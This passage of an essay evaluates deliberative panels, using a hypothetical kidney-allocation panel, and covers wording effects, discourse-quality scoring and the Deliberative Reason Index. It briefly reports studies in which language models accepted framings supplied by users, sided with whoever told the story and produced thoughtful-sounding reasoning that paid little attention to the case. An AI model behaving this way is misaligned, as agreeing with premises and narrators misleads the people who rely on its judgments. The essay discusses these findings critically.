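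None of these advantages is related to whose preferences deserved more weight, and reruns reveal them only if researchers vary the relevant feature. Anthis and colleagues assigned the speaking order and the models at random, so they could detect these effects. But one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote every group's final policy. If it tends to favour particular priorities, all 5,947 discussions share that tendency, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

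Simulated people may also be too much alike. Anthis and colleagues gave theirs detailed life stories to reduce this problem, and say they did not intend the simulations as accurate forecasts of human behaviour. They also cite research in which agents assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own views during a debate. A thousand simulated kidney panels could therefore converge on the model's opinion while appearing to represent a divided public.

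A simulated panel is safer as a rehearsal for human panels than as a replacement for them. The health service could run its weekend programme with simulated members, shuffling the order of speakers and witnesses and changing the model that writes the summary. If any of these changes alters the verdict, the organisers know what to vary in the human panels. If none does, they still have to run them, because people get tired, make friends and sometimes don't turn up.

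## Robustness to the wording of the question

The health service's poll asked whether past heavy drinking should lower a patient's priority for a donated kidney, and 62% said yes. Suppose the service asks another random sample whether patients who never drank heavily should get higher priority than those who did, and 74% say yes. In a queue, moving one group down is the same as moving the other up, so the two questions seem to describe the same rule. The 12-point gap is a *wording effect*, a change in answers caused by rephrasing or reordering a question without changing its meaning.

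Wording can affect the result in other places besides the question. The briefing may refer to "alcoholics" or to "patients with a history of alcohol dependence". The ballot may list "lower priority" first or last. A human or machine mediator works from instructions, and "find what the group agrees on" will probably lead to a different discussion from "set out where the group disagrees". Readers may also like the verdict better if it is written up as "former drinkers should wait their turn like everyone else" than as "the health service should ignore past drinking".

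### Why phrasing should not matter, and when it may

A wording effect can expose an error in the same way as contradictory verdicts from two panels. The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton explains why in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), using the case of diverting a runaway trolley. If a person judges this wrong when told that it kills one person, but would approve if told that it saves five, at least one of the two judgments is mistaken, because the description doesn't change the act.

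Robustness to wording also matters if the aim is full-consideration opinion, since nobody's considered view of a rule should depend on which version of the question they were asked. It matters for legitimacy too, because a patient who loses her place in the queue can complain that a drafter decided the matter by choosing a phrase. Even someone who denies that there are moral truths has reason to object to judgments that change with the wording, if he wants policy to follow what people care about.

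The political scientist James Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, notes that many scholars take framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent, although they don't agree on what a framing effect is. The best defense of citizens is that some rephrasings carry information. An official who asks about *lowering* drinkers' priority for transplants implies that they now have the same priority as everyone else, and that the service is considering a penalty. An official who asks about *raising* other patients' priority implies a reward. A respondent who knows little about transplants may sensibly rely on what the wording implies.

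This reply is a better defence of the poll's respondents than of the panel's members. Someone who has spent two days with transplant doctors knows how the transplant queue works and should learn nothing new from a hint in the ballot paper. If the 12-point gap came from information that only one wording supplied, a good briefing would give everyone that information and the gap should close.

### How large wording effects are

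Demaree-Cotton reviewed experiments in which two groups judged the same cases under different descriptions or in a different order, and calculated the difference between the percentages of each group that gave a particular judgment. In one, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read first about a stranger buying the car and last about a friend buying it, 88% judged the lie to the friend worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that a participant picked at random had a 22% chance of judging differently in the other order. Across the experiments with a significant effect, about 80% of people on average would have judged the same either way, which she thinks is reliable enough for moral intuitions to deserve some initial trust.

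McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups doesn't give the chance that the wording determined a particular person's judgment. Some people may move one way and others the opposite way, and the subtraction hides everyone who cancels out. From totals of 88% and 66%, anything between 22% and 46% of participants might have judged differently in the other order, so Demaree-Cotton's figure is a minimum. The way to find out is to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did so for four types of framing and found that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. (Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the McDonald study, and Demaree-Cotton's paper is a reply to his earlier argument that moral intuitions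 are unreliable.)

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options either positively, as in lives saved, or negatively, as in lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and many published results were only just statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for the missing studies, the effect fell to 0.22. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, these effects correspond to gaps of roughly 20 and 9 percentage points between the two wordings.

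About 85% of the effects in the main analysis came from a single scenario or variations on it, the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981 and that Schwitzgebel and Cushman adapted for philosophers. In the original, 72% chose the certain option when told it would save 200 of 600 people, and 22% chose it when told that 400 would die. Demaree-Cotton left this experiment out because participants say which programme they favour, not which is morally right, and she suspects that answers about preference are easier to sway. Most of her own evidence concerns the order of trolley cases and similar dilemmas. The two reviews therefore measure different things, and neither is about rules for a queue. A 12-point effect on the kidney question is plausible, but the research doesn't predict it.

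The order in which people read cases affects some moral judgments more than others. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton reports, 34% of people said that turning the trolley was obligatory when they read that case first, but 11% did when they had just read about pushing a man into its path. Order made little difference to judgments about pushing the man, which 46% found acceptable in one order and 48% in the other. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes, so she expects everyday moral convictions to be steadier than verdicts on strange dilemmas. Answers to the kidney question should be more sensitive to framing because the question is unfamiliar to most people.

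A yes-or-no count can also miss part of the effect of wording. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing is a problem for moral philosophy even when it changes only how strongly people hold their verdicts. A panel member might say yes to both kidney questions but be nearly certain about one and doubtful about the other. Organisers could detect this by asking members to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

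Several wordings affect a panel at once. If the question, briefing, order of options, mediator's instructions and draft verdict each independently had a one-in-five chance of deciding a member's answer, at least one would do so about two times in three. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and notes that nobody had tested how such influences combine.

### Labels that the question helped to make

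The data that developers use to train chatbots have the same weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing and that the same people had rated for harm. In 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

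Ghafouri and colleagues take such swings as a sign that the question often creates the preference. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the other half, so removing the most inconsistent ones made the pool stricter as well as more consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a bias that inconsistent raters introduce. Part of it could be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. A consistency test will therefore tend to keep raters like her whether or not they read the prompts more carefully.

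They also think it can be reasonable to treat someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. The health service could apply this idea to its poll by giving each wording to half the sample and reporting the average, 68%. That average would not depend on one drafter's wording, but the respondents would not have thought any harder about kidneys. A panel that claims to improve on raw opinion should therefore do better than a poll with mixed wordings, which costs far less.

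### Whether discussion helps

Druckman then tested whether conversation weakens framing. He and Kjersten Nelson gave people an article that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or special interests, and had some of them discuss the issue afterwards. The article's influence persisted when everyone in a group had read the same version, but disappeared when the group mixed readers of both. The two versions raised different considerations, so this isn't strictly a wording effect. But in a later experiment, Druckman found that mixed groups also weakened the effect of switching between logically equivalent descriptions, including those in the disease problem.

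The condition matters for panels because all members normally receive the same briefing. A panel that reads only about "lowering drinkers' priority" resembles the groups in which everyone had read the same article, and two days of talk may leave the slant unchanged. Organisers could give each half of the panel a different version of the briefing and have the two halves deliberate together. Delay alone seems to do little, at least when it lasts only seconds, since the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to pause and reflect were no less susceptible to wording.

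### The wording effect before and after

A small wording effect in the refined output is not yet evidence of refinement, because the question may have been a steady one to begin with. The test has to compare the effect on raw opinion with the effect on the refined output. Let $p_A$ be the share who say yes to the first wording and $p_B$ the share who say yes to the second. The reduction is

$$R = (p_B - p_A)_{\text{raw}} - (p_B - p_A)_{\text{refined}}.$$

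In the raw polls, the two wordings give results 12 points apart. Suppose that panels using the first wording average 48%, as the first two panels did, and panels using the second average 52%. The refined effect is then 4 points, and $R$ is 12 − 4 = 8.

Two panels can't show this, since chance alone often puts eight points between two panels of 50. An organiser who ran one panel per wording would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a true reduction of eight points. With 2,000 people polled per wording and $k$ panels of 50 per wording, the standard error of $R$ is about

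$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{2000} + \frac{2 \times 0.25}{50k}}.$$

For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true reduction must be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error must therefore be no more than 2.86 points, which requires about 18 panels per wording, or 1,800 panel members in all. Polling more people would help only a little, since even with a poll of unlimited size the study would need 13 panels per wording.

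The calculation assumes that the true effects are exactly 12 and 4 points, that opinion is close to evenly split, that different people answer in every group, and that panel members' votes are independent. The last assumption is the weakest. If members of the same panel are only slightly more alike than members of different ones ($\rho = 0.05$ in the formula for effective sample size), the number of panels needed per wording rises from 18 to about 61.

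A more efficient design gives every panel the same briefing, then gives each half of the panel a different version of the final ballot. With 36 panels, this needs the same 1,800 people, but a discussion that shifts a whole panel's views shifts both halves together, so similarity among members of a panel matters much less. However, the design measures only the effect of the ballot's wording. It would not detect a slant in the shared briefing, because the slant would affect both halves equally.

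### A steadier model that was easier to lead

A process can become robust to one kind of rewording and more vulnerable to another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then judged them in pairs. Training rewarded the winning arguments. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would also make the model a good judge.

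They then tested the model on material it had not seen in training. They swapped the order of the options in ambiguous moral scenarios, gave it everyday requests for advice, and asked it to pick the moral of a fable. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
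| Accepted the framing in the user's request | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picked the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The model became more willing to reach a verdict on whatever premise the user supplied, although training improved its results on the first measure and the four examples improved them further. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach them, and that the easiest premise to start from is the one in the prompt. With the four examples, the model also called 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, compared with five without them.

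The rise in accepted framing is small, and the model scored its own answers. A larger model that scored the same answers also found a rise, but the two scorers agreed only weakly about individual answers. The team trained one small model, once for each version of the method. The fables give stronger evidence that steadier answers need not be more accurate, because they have reference answers and the score fell.

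For the kidney panel, this means testing the effect of loaded premises as well as the order of options. One ballot might begin, "Since heavy drinkers bring kidney disease on themselves", and another might omit that clause. The two aren't equivalent, because the first adds a claim. But members who have spent two days with doctors should notice that the claim is sweeping and answer much as they would without it.

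The order in which arguments are presented can also affect how a panel works. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had their model compare arguments written by people, swapping the two arguments reversed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after, so its consistency did not carry over to judging. A larger model did much better, reversing its preference in only 2.6% of the pairs where people's preference was strongest.

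AI summaries can also be sensitive to the order of their input. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI to support public deliberation, but acknowledge that its summaries often under-represent minority views. They cite Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), who studied models that summarised tweets from three American dialect communities. Changing the order of the groups' tweets altered how fairly the summaries represented each group, while the quality of the writing stayed steady. An organiser who uses a model to summarise 1,000 public comments can check for this by shuffling the comments before each of 20 runs and counting how often each minority argument appears in the summaries.

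### Who decides that two questions are the same

The wording test requires someone to decide that two wordings are equivalent, which can itself be a moral judgment. The test may therefore be less independent than it looks, even though the panel could fail it and no judge has to know the right answer.

McDonald and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent only if their options had the same expected value, meaning the same average outcome once chance is taken into account. This works well for "200 saved" and "400 die", but less well where people dispute whether only outcomes matter. Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die, even when one person dies either way. Others think the difference is an illusion created by how we describe the two acts.

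Suppose one wording asks whether the health service should take heavy drinkers *off* the waiting list, and another asks whether it should decline to put them *on* it. If the same patients miss out under both policies, someone who cares only about outcomes will call any gap between the answers a wording effect. Someone who thinks taking away a patient's place is worse than never offering one will call the gap a sensible response to a moral difference. If the organisers take the first view, a panel that keeps the distinction after two days' thought will fail the test for holding a moral view. The organisers will then have assumed an answer to part of the question they asked the panel to consider.

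Published estimates of unreliability depend on which wording changes researchers treat as irrelevant. In one study in Demaree-Cotton's review, 19% of lay people said that "you" would be obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, while 53% said that "Jim" would be. Researchers had treated the change of person as irrelevant, but Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because readers know a good deal about their own feelings, motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's. If she is right, the 34-point gap is not evidence of unreliability.

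People's answers about which wordings are equivalent also depend on how the cases are presented, so asking the public would not settle the question. In one of Haidt and Baron's cases, 80% of people judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when they read about the omission first, compared with 50% when they read about the act first.

Organisers can limit the problem by having people with opposed moral views check the wordings before the weekend, and keeping only the pairs that both sides accept as the same question. Both sides would probably accept "lower priority for past drinkers" and "higher priority for everyone else", but not "take off the list" and "don't put on the list". The test then no longer favours one side, although it covers fewer of the wordings that might sway a panel.

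### How a dogmatic process passes

A panel whose staff told it for two days that nobody should ever suffer for past behaviour might vote 2% in favour under either wording. The wording effect would fall from 12 points to zero, a better result than the four points for panels that heard both sides. Any process that pushes opinion close to 0% or 100% will do well on this test, whether through conviction or understanding, because it leaves little room for the wording to make a difference.

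The test is more informative alongside a second test that changes something relevant. The organisers could run further panels with the same programme but tell them that the patients are still drinking heavily. Most moral views treat this as a reason to reconsider the case, if only because continued drinking may affect how long a new kidney lasts. A panel that moves four points when the wording changes and 20 points when the patients' behaviour changes is responding mainly to the case. The panel that votes 2% whatever the organisers tell it is also steady, but only because it has stopped paying attention to the patients.

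## Scoring the reasoning rather than the verdict

A panel that votes the same way whatever the organisers tell it about the patients is steady for a bad reason, but nobody could tell why from the vote alone. Some researchers therefore score how a group reached its verdict instead of the verdict itself. They can do this without knowing whether past drinking should count, since a panel that voted yes and a panel that voted no could both score well, or both badly. Philosophers' rubrics score the reasoning in a finished argument. Other methods score the discussion itself, or look for a pattern in what the members believe before and after it.

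### Coding the discussion

Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues designed the Discourse Quality Index, published in 2003, for parliamentary debates. Coders read a transcript and score each speech for whether the speaker justifies a position, respects other people, engages with opposing arguments and looks for a constructive solution. On the kidney panel, "Drinkers should wait longer" would score lower for justification than "Drinkers should wait longer, because a relapse could destroy the new kidney". A member who also responded to the doctor's view that relapses are rare would score higher for engagement.

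The coders check whether a speaker gives a reason, not whether the reason is true. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) object in *How Deliberation Happens* that the index treats good deliberation as good procedure and can't detect whether people weighed everything relevant. One of those colleagues, André Bächtiger, helped design the index. The index also can't be used to compare the panel with the poll, because 1,000 people answering a survey produce no discussion to code.

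Such scores may also favour certain speakers. Niemeyer and colleagues cite a study of Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, in which the least educated participants scored lowest for deliberative skill. A former drinker who describes a year on dialysis might change more minds than anyone else on the kidney panel but earn few points for justification.

Senghor and Racine (2022), in *How to evaluate the quality of an ethical deliberation?*, propose criteria that give more weight to such testimony. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of deliberation as rehearsing possible actions in imagination to find one that helps people flourish. They divide a deliberation into understanding the problem, imagining actions and comparing them, and apply seven criteria:

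| Criterion | What it requires | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative diversity | People with different experiences take part, and the group takes each experience into account | All three |
| Experiential literacy | Members understand what an experience means to the person who had it | Understanding, imagining |
| Organisation of experiences | The group uses these experiences to define and solve the problem | Understanding |
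| Reflective capacity to instrumentalise the experiences of others | Members draw on other people's experiences to judge what would work and whom it would help or harm | Imagining |
| Interactional creativity | The group considers proposals fairly, whatever the status of the person making them | Imagining |
| Openness of agents | Members hear proposals without prejudging whether they are feasible or desirable | Comparing |
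| Quality of the reformulation of scenarios | Members learn from one another and improve the proposals | Comparing |

Senghor and Racine want to evaluate the deliberation and let people judge the resulting action by its effects. Their scale is provisional, and two coders could easily disagree about whether a member had shown "reflective capacity". The last criterion also seems to reward change, because a panel that began with a good plan, tested it hard and kept it would have few reformulations to show.

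### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and colleagues take a different approach that needs no transcript. They ask whether a group's disagreements about what to do match its disagreements about why. Each member privately answers the same survey before and after the deliberation. Members first arrange 20 to 40 statements, drawn from public debate, from "most agree" to "most disagree". These statements, called *considerations*, include facts, values and personal attitudes. Members then rank a set of options, usually fewer than ten. In a jury about a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, one consideration was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and the options ranged from paving the road to closing it.

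For every pair of members, the researchers calculate how far the two agree about the considerations and how far they agree about the options. They use a correlation, which is 1 when two people put things in the same order and −1 when their orders are opposite. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) as

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho_s(C_i, C_j) - \rho_s(P_i, P_j)\right|,$$

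where $C_i$ is member $i$'s ordering of the considerations, $P_i$ is the same member's ranking of the options, $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The index is therefore 1 minus twice the average gap between the two kinds of agreement. Flechtner gives its range as −1 to 1, but it falls below −1 if the average gap exceeds 1.

Suppose three members of the kidney panel, Noor, Owen and Petra, order five considerations, with 1 for the statement they agree with most:

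| Consideration | Noor | Owen | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction limits a person's choices | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Patients will hide their drinking if it counts against them | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Kidneys should go where they will last longest | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rules that seem unfair will put people off donating | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| People are responsible for illnesses they bring on themselves | 5 | 4 | 1 |

They also rank four options, with 1 for their favourite:

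| Option | Noor | Owen | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore past drinking | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lower priority only for patients who still drink heavily | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Take a few points off for past heavy drinking | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Put past heavy drinkers last | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The correlations are then:

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and Owen | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
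| Noor and Petra | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Owen and Petra | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4. Noor and Petra are the most consistent pair even though they disagree about almost everything, because their different reasons go with different choices. Noor and Owen are the least consistent, because they have nearly the same reasons but prefer different options.

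Suppose Owen then decides that if addiction limits people's choices, it makes little sense to take points off for drinking. He moves "ignore past drinking" from third place to second, above the points deduction. Every gap is now 0.1, and the index rises to 0.8. Niemeyer and colleagues count a group as reasoning well when its members share an understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them, so the three can score well even though they still disagree.

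Scores from different forums are strictly comparable only if the forums used the same survey and the scores were calculated with the same formula. Niemeyer and colleagues measure each gap as a distance on a chart, and *deliberr*, a software package for calculating the index (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), offers both an original and an adjusted version. The package can also shuffle the data thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one.

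### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, 17 of them minipublics and two made up of stakeholders, on subjects such as biobanks, climate change and a bridge. The index rose in 16 and fell in three, and the average rise was about 0.11. Eleven of the 16 rises were statistically significant at the 5% level.

The 12-person Daintree jury had the largest rise in score, from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues think that misleading claims from environmental and development campaigners had divided people who already agreed on much of what mattered, and that the jury undid this division.

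The control groups are stronger evidence than the count of 16 out of 19, but only two of the studies had one. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the score of 20 people who only answered the survey twice fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the scores of two groups that deliberated rose by 0.19 and 0.24. In a study of an Australian jury on genome editing, the control group's score rose by 0.02 and the jury's by 0.13. The 0.12 fall in the Uppsala control group is as large as the typical effect of deliberating, so the result of any single forum is weak evidence. The scores also cover only 387 of the 722 people who took part.

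Participants' age, gender and education made little difference, and longer forums did no better than short ones. What mattered most was *group building*, the work that organisers do at the start to prepare people to deliberate together. Niemeyer and colleagues graded it on five levels. Averaging the changes they report for each forum gives:

| Group building | Forums | Average change in the index |
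|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 1 | −0.13 |
| Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| Staff brief members on how to deliberate | 4 | +0.13 |
| Members work out their own rules | 10 | +0.20 |
| Own rules, plus exercises such as mindfulness training | 1 | +0.24 |

Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to trust. People who don't suspect one another's motives listen to views they dislike, and people keep to rules they wrote themselves. They also expect a group that works well together to share the work of checking experts' claims, which would explain why group building helped most on complex subjects. Without group building, complexity held groups back. Forums with direct influence on policy also tended to do worse on the most complex subjects, perhaps because members argued strategically for the option they wanted.

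The pattern is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned the 19 forums to levels of group building, and organisers who put more effort into group building probably put more effort into other things too. Among the ten forums whose members wrote their own rules, the change ranged from −0.07 to +0.56. The two Uppsala groups discussed the same topic with different amounts of group building, and the gain from the extra group building was only 0.05.

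### Coherent and wrong

A higher index does not prove that a group's reasoning is better, and better reasoning does not guarantee better judgments. The index measures whether members' differences over reasons match their differences over options, not whether anyone's reasons support the option they chose. Suppose we swap the names of the first and last options on all three final ballots. Noor, who thinks addiction limits people's choices, now wants past drinkers to go last, and Petra, who holds people responsible for their illnesses, now wants to ignore past drinking. Every correlation stays the same, so the index is still 0.8. Real people are unlikely to choose so directly against their reasons, but they may well share a milder mistake, such as a false belief about how long former drinkers keep a new kidney. A group whose members share all their prejudices and rank everything identically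 would score a perfect 1.

Reflective equilibrium has the same weakness, here in a group rather than one person. Defenders could reply that consistency is still a good sign, because careless people rarely achieve it. That seems right for a group that stays divided, like Noor and Petra, but it is much less convincing when everyone has come to agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of language models the starting answers of 100 human groups on the Wason task, a logic puzzle with a correct answer. The models reached full consensus more often than the people, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairest comparisons, but their consensus did not track whether they were right. This is indirect evidence, since full consensus is not the same as a high index.

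The index also can't show whether a member changed a choice to fit the reasons or the reverse. Suppose Owen keeps his original ranking of the options, including his liking for a points deduction, and tries to justify it by moving the reason "people are responsible for illnesses they bring on themselves" from fourth place to second. The index rises from 0.4 to 0.87, slightly more than when he changed his mind about the options. Researchers can partly check for this by reporting the two kinds of agreement separately.

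Niemeyer and colleagues argue that group pressure would lower the index, because people would converge on the options without converging on the considerations. But this depends on where a group starts. If Owen copied Noor's ranking of the options to please her, the index would rise from 0.4 to 0.67, because the two already agreed about the considerations. Niemeyer and colleagues say that many of their forums began with more agreement about considerations than about options. Conformity could therefore have raised the scores of those forums too. They also reply, more convincingly, that members answered in private and that pairs who went on disagreeing about both considerations and options also became more consistent.

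A thoughtful dissenter can even lower the score. A fourth member might rank the considerations exactly as Noor does but want past drinkers to go last, because she thinks people whose addiction limits their choices are likely to relapse. Her reasoning is easy to follow, but the list has no statement about relapse, so the formula counts her as inconsistent. The organisers could add one if they thought of it in time. Niemeyer and colleagues hold that a group should decide for itself what is relevant, but the organisers have to write the survey before the group meets.

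### One theory of democracy

The chapter *Deliberative reason index* (2022) lists as an advantage that the method evaluates outcomes "without imposing external standards on their content". This is true of the verdicts, since the index favors neither paving the Daintree road nor closing it. But it does apply a standard to groups, that members should share a framework for connecting reasons with choices. This standard comes from deliberative democracy, the theory that decisions gain authority from citizens reasoning together.

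Someone who thinks democracy consists of counting preferences fairly would care more about whether the panel's vote was representative than about how well its members' reasons matched. Flechtner concedes this, and adds that the index doesn't measure power, recognition, or ways of communicating other than argument, such as the former drinker's story. One response is to state the theory behind the index openly. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes a project that first defends a set of democratic principles and then derives indicators from them, so that people who reject the principles can see why they should ignore the score.

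Participants may also learn to say what coders look for. If staff tell the kidney panel on Friday to give reasons and acknowledge other views, coders will find more of both in Sunday's transcript, whether or not anyone has thought harder. Language models can sound thoughtful while paying little attention to the case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored the stage of moral reasoning in models' explanations of six dilemmas. It reports that every model scored above 0.90 out of 1 for consistency across the dilemmas, while people typically score well below 0.60 because their reasoning varies with the case. The Deliberative Reason Index is harder to raise just by sounding thoughtful, since it uses private rankings instead of speeches, and few members could work out which answers would raise it.

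### Language models that talk well

Flechtner's August 2026 paper tests models on both kinds of score. It uses 1,980 simulations from the *Can LLMs deliberate?* benchmark. In each, five AI agents considered one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice without deliberating. In another third, they also deliberated after a brief instruction, and in the rest they did so after an instruction to be respectful, give reasons, consider others' perspectives and avoid premature consensus.

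The models' discussions averaged 2.94 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which runs from 0 to 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for human speakers at Europolis. But with the fuller instruction, the models' score on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies, and the gain was not robust across topics. It was largest on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the score fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Polite, well-justified discussion is therefore weak evidence that a group has brought its reasons and choices into line.

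The agents also began with about a third of the human groups' diversity of views. In a pilot of another 60 discussions, Flechtner gave them contrasting viewpoints based on real participants' answers. This made them more diverse than the human groups, but the index still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about options, whereas people's agreement rose more on options. Flechtner infers that the agents adjusted their values to suit their preferences, as Owen did when he looked for a justification. The data don't fully support this inference, because such adjustments should have raised the index.

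Flechtner warns that the index captures only a "behavioural signature" of deliberation. A model that integrated other perspectives and one that imitated the result would produce the same survey pattern. The paper therefore treats a good score as necessary for claiming that a model deliberates, but not as proof that it does. Requiring a good score may itself be too strict, since a group whose members were consistent from the start has little room to improve, and the index also fell in three of the 19 human forums.

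### Circular by definition

These scores mostly escape circularity by influence. Nobody asks the members whether they approve of their verdict, so enjoying the two days can't by itself raise the index. The process can also fail, as it did in three forums. Some risk remains, because a persuasive briefing could give everyone the same links between reasons and options. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that experts could in principle raise the index this way, but they think it unlikely when speakers from different sides take part, and they found no sign of it. A sham panel with a one-sided briefing would test whether they are right.

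Selection is a larger worry. In one of the 19 forums, on climate change, the firmest sceptics left once they realised their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning score then improved. Organisers should report the starting score with and without the people who left.

The most serious threat is a circular definition of good judgment. If organisers define a good judgment as one reached through respectful, reason-giving discussion, teach the panel to discuss that way, and then cite high scores for respect and reasons as proof of a good judgment, they have only tested whether their teaching worked. The Deliberative Reason Index avoids the crudest form of this problem, but it can't support a claim about moral truth because it doesn't favour any verdict over another. It is better evidence of full-consideration opinion, because a person whose choices don't follow from her own reasons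 would probably revise one or the other if she noticed.

Unlike coded discussion, the index has the practical advantage that the health service can apply it to raw opinion. The poll's respondents could answer the same survey as the panel, and the service could calculate the index for random groups of 50 of them, the same size as the panel. Suppose these groups average 0.30, while the panel goes from 0.30 to 0.55. That would be fair evidence that the panel's votes follow its members' reasons more closely than the poll's do. The organisers should then ask the pairs with the widest remaining gaps to explain their choices, since some of them may have a good reason that nobody put on the list.

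## Trying the process on questions with known answers

Even if the kidney panel's votes match its members' reasons more closely than poll answers match respondents' reasons, both the reasons and the votes could be wrong. Some questions, though, have answers that anyone can look up. The health service could ask 50 people to estimate how many of the kidneys transplanted ten years ago still work, once on arrival and again after two days of briefing and discussion. The briefing would have to leave out the answer, or the test would only show whether people had read it. If the final estimates are much closer to hospital records than a poll's average is, the organisers can argue as follows.

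1. The process gives more accurate answers than raw opinion on questions with known answers.
2. A process that does this also gives better answers than raw opinion on moral questions.
3. So the panel's verdict on past drinking is probably better than the poll's.

The first premise isn't circular by definition, because the records fix the right answer in advance. It isn't circular by influence, because a weekend of discussion can't alter the records, or by selection, because nobody has to choose judges. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, the *transfer premise*, that the skill carries over from questions with known answers to moral ones.

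### What small groups add to a large crowd

A process has to beat simple averaging, which is a strong rival because individual errors tend to cancel out. Errors that everybody shares don't. If $n$ people guess independently, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $b$ is the error they share and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their guesses. Suppose 70% of former drinkers' new kidneys still work after five years, but people guess 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 1,000 guesses will be about 30 points out, and a million guesses would do no better. Now suppose that discussion in small groups halves the shared error to 15 points, and that the groups' answers vary as much as the individual guesses did. The average of only four group answers will typically be about 18 points out.

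In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues report a similar result from a public event in Buenos Aires. They asked 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each one alone. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

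The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its own members' first answers. The large gain came from combining the answers of separate groups, so a health service that wants a similar benefit should split its panel into several groups that talk separately, then combine their answers.

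A second try alone does not explain the improvement. On the four questions that nobody discussed, people's second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The real groups also did better than all seven simple ways of combining members' first answers that the researchers simulated, which included taking the median and following the most confident person. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions.

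This is good evidence that short discussions can correct shared errors of fact, though it comes from four questions. The significance tests compare 1,000 random resamplings of the same groups, so their tiny p-values are little evidence that the result would hold for other questions. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where a group can easily judge whether an answer is correct and nobody gains by voting strategically, neither of which is true of the kidney question.

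### Counting disks and predicting reviewers

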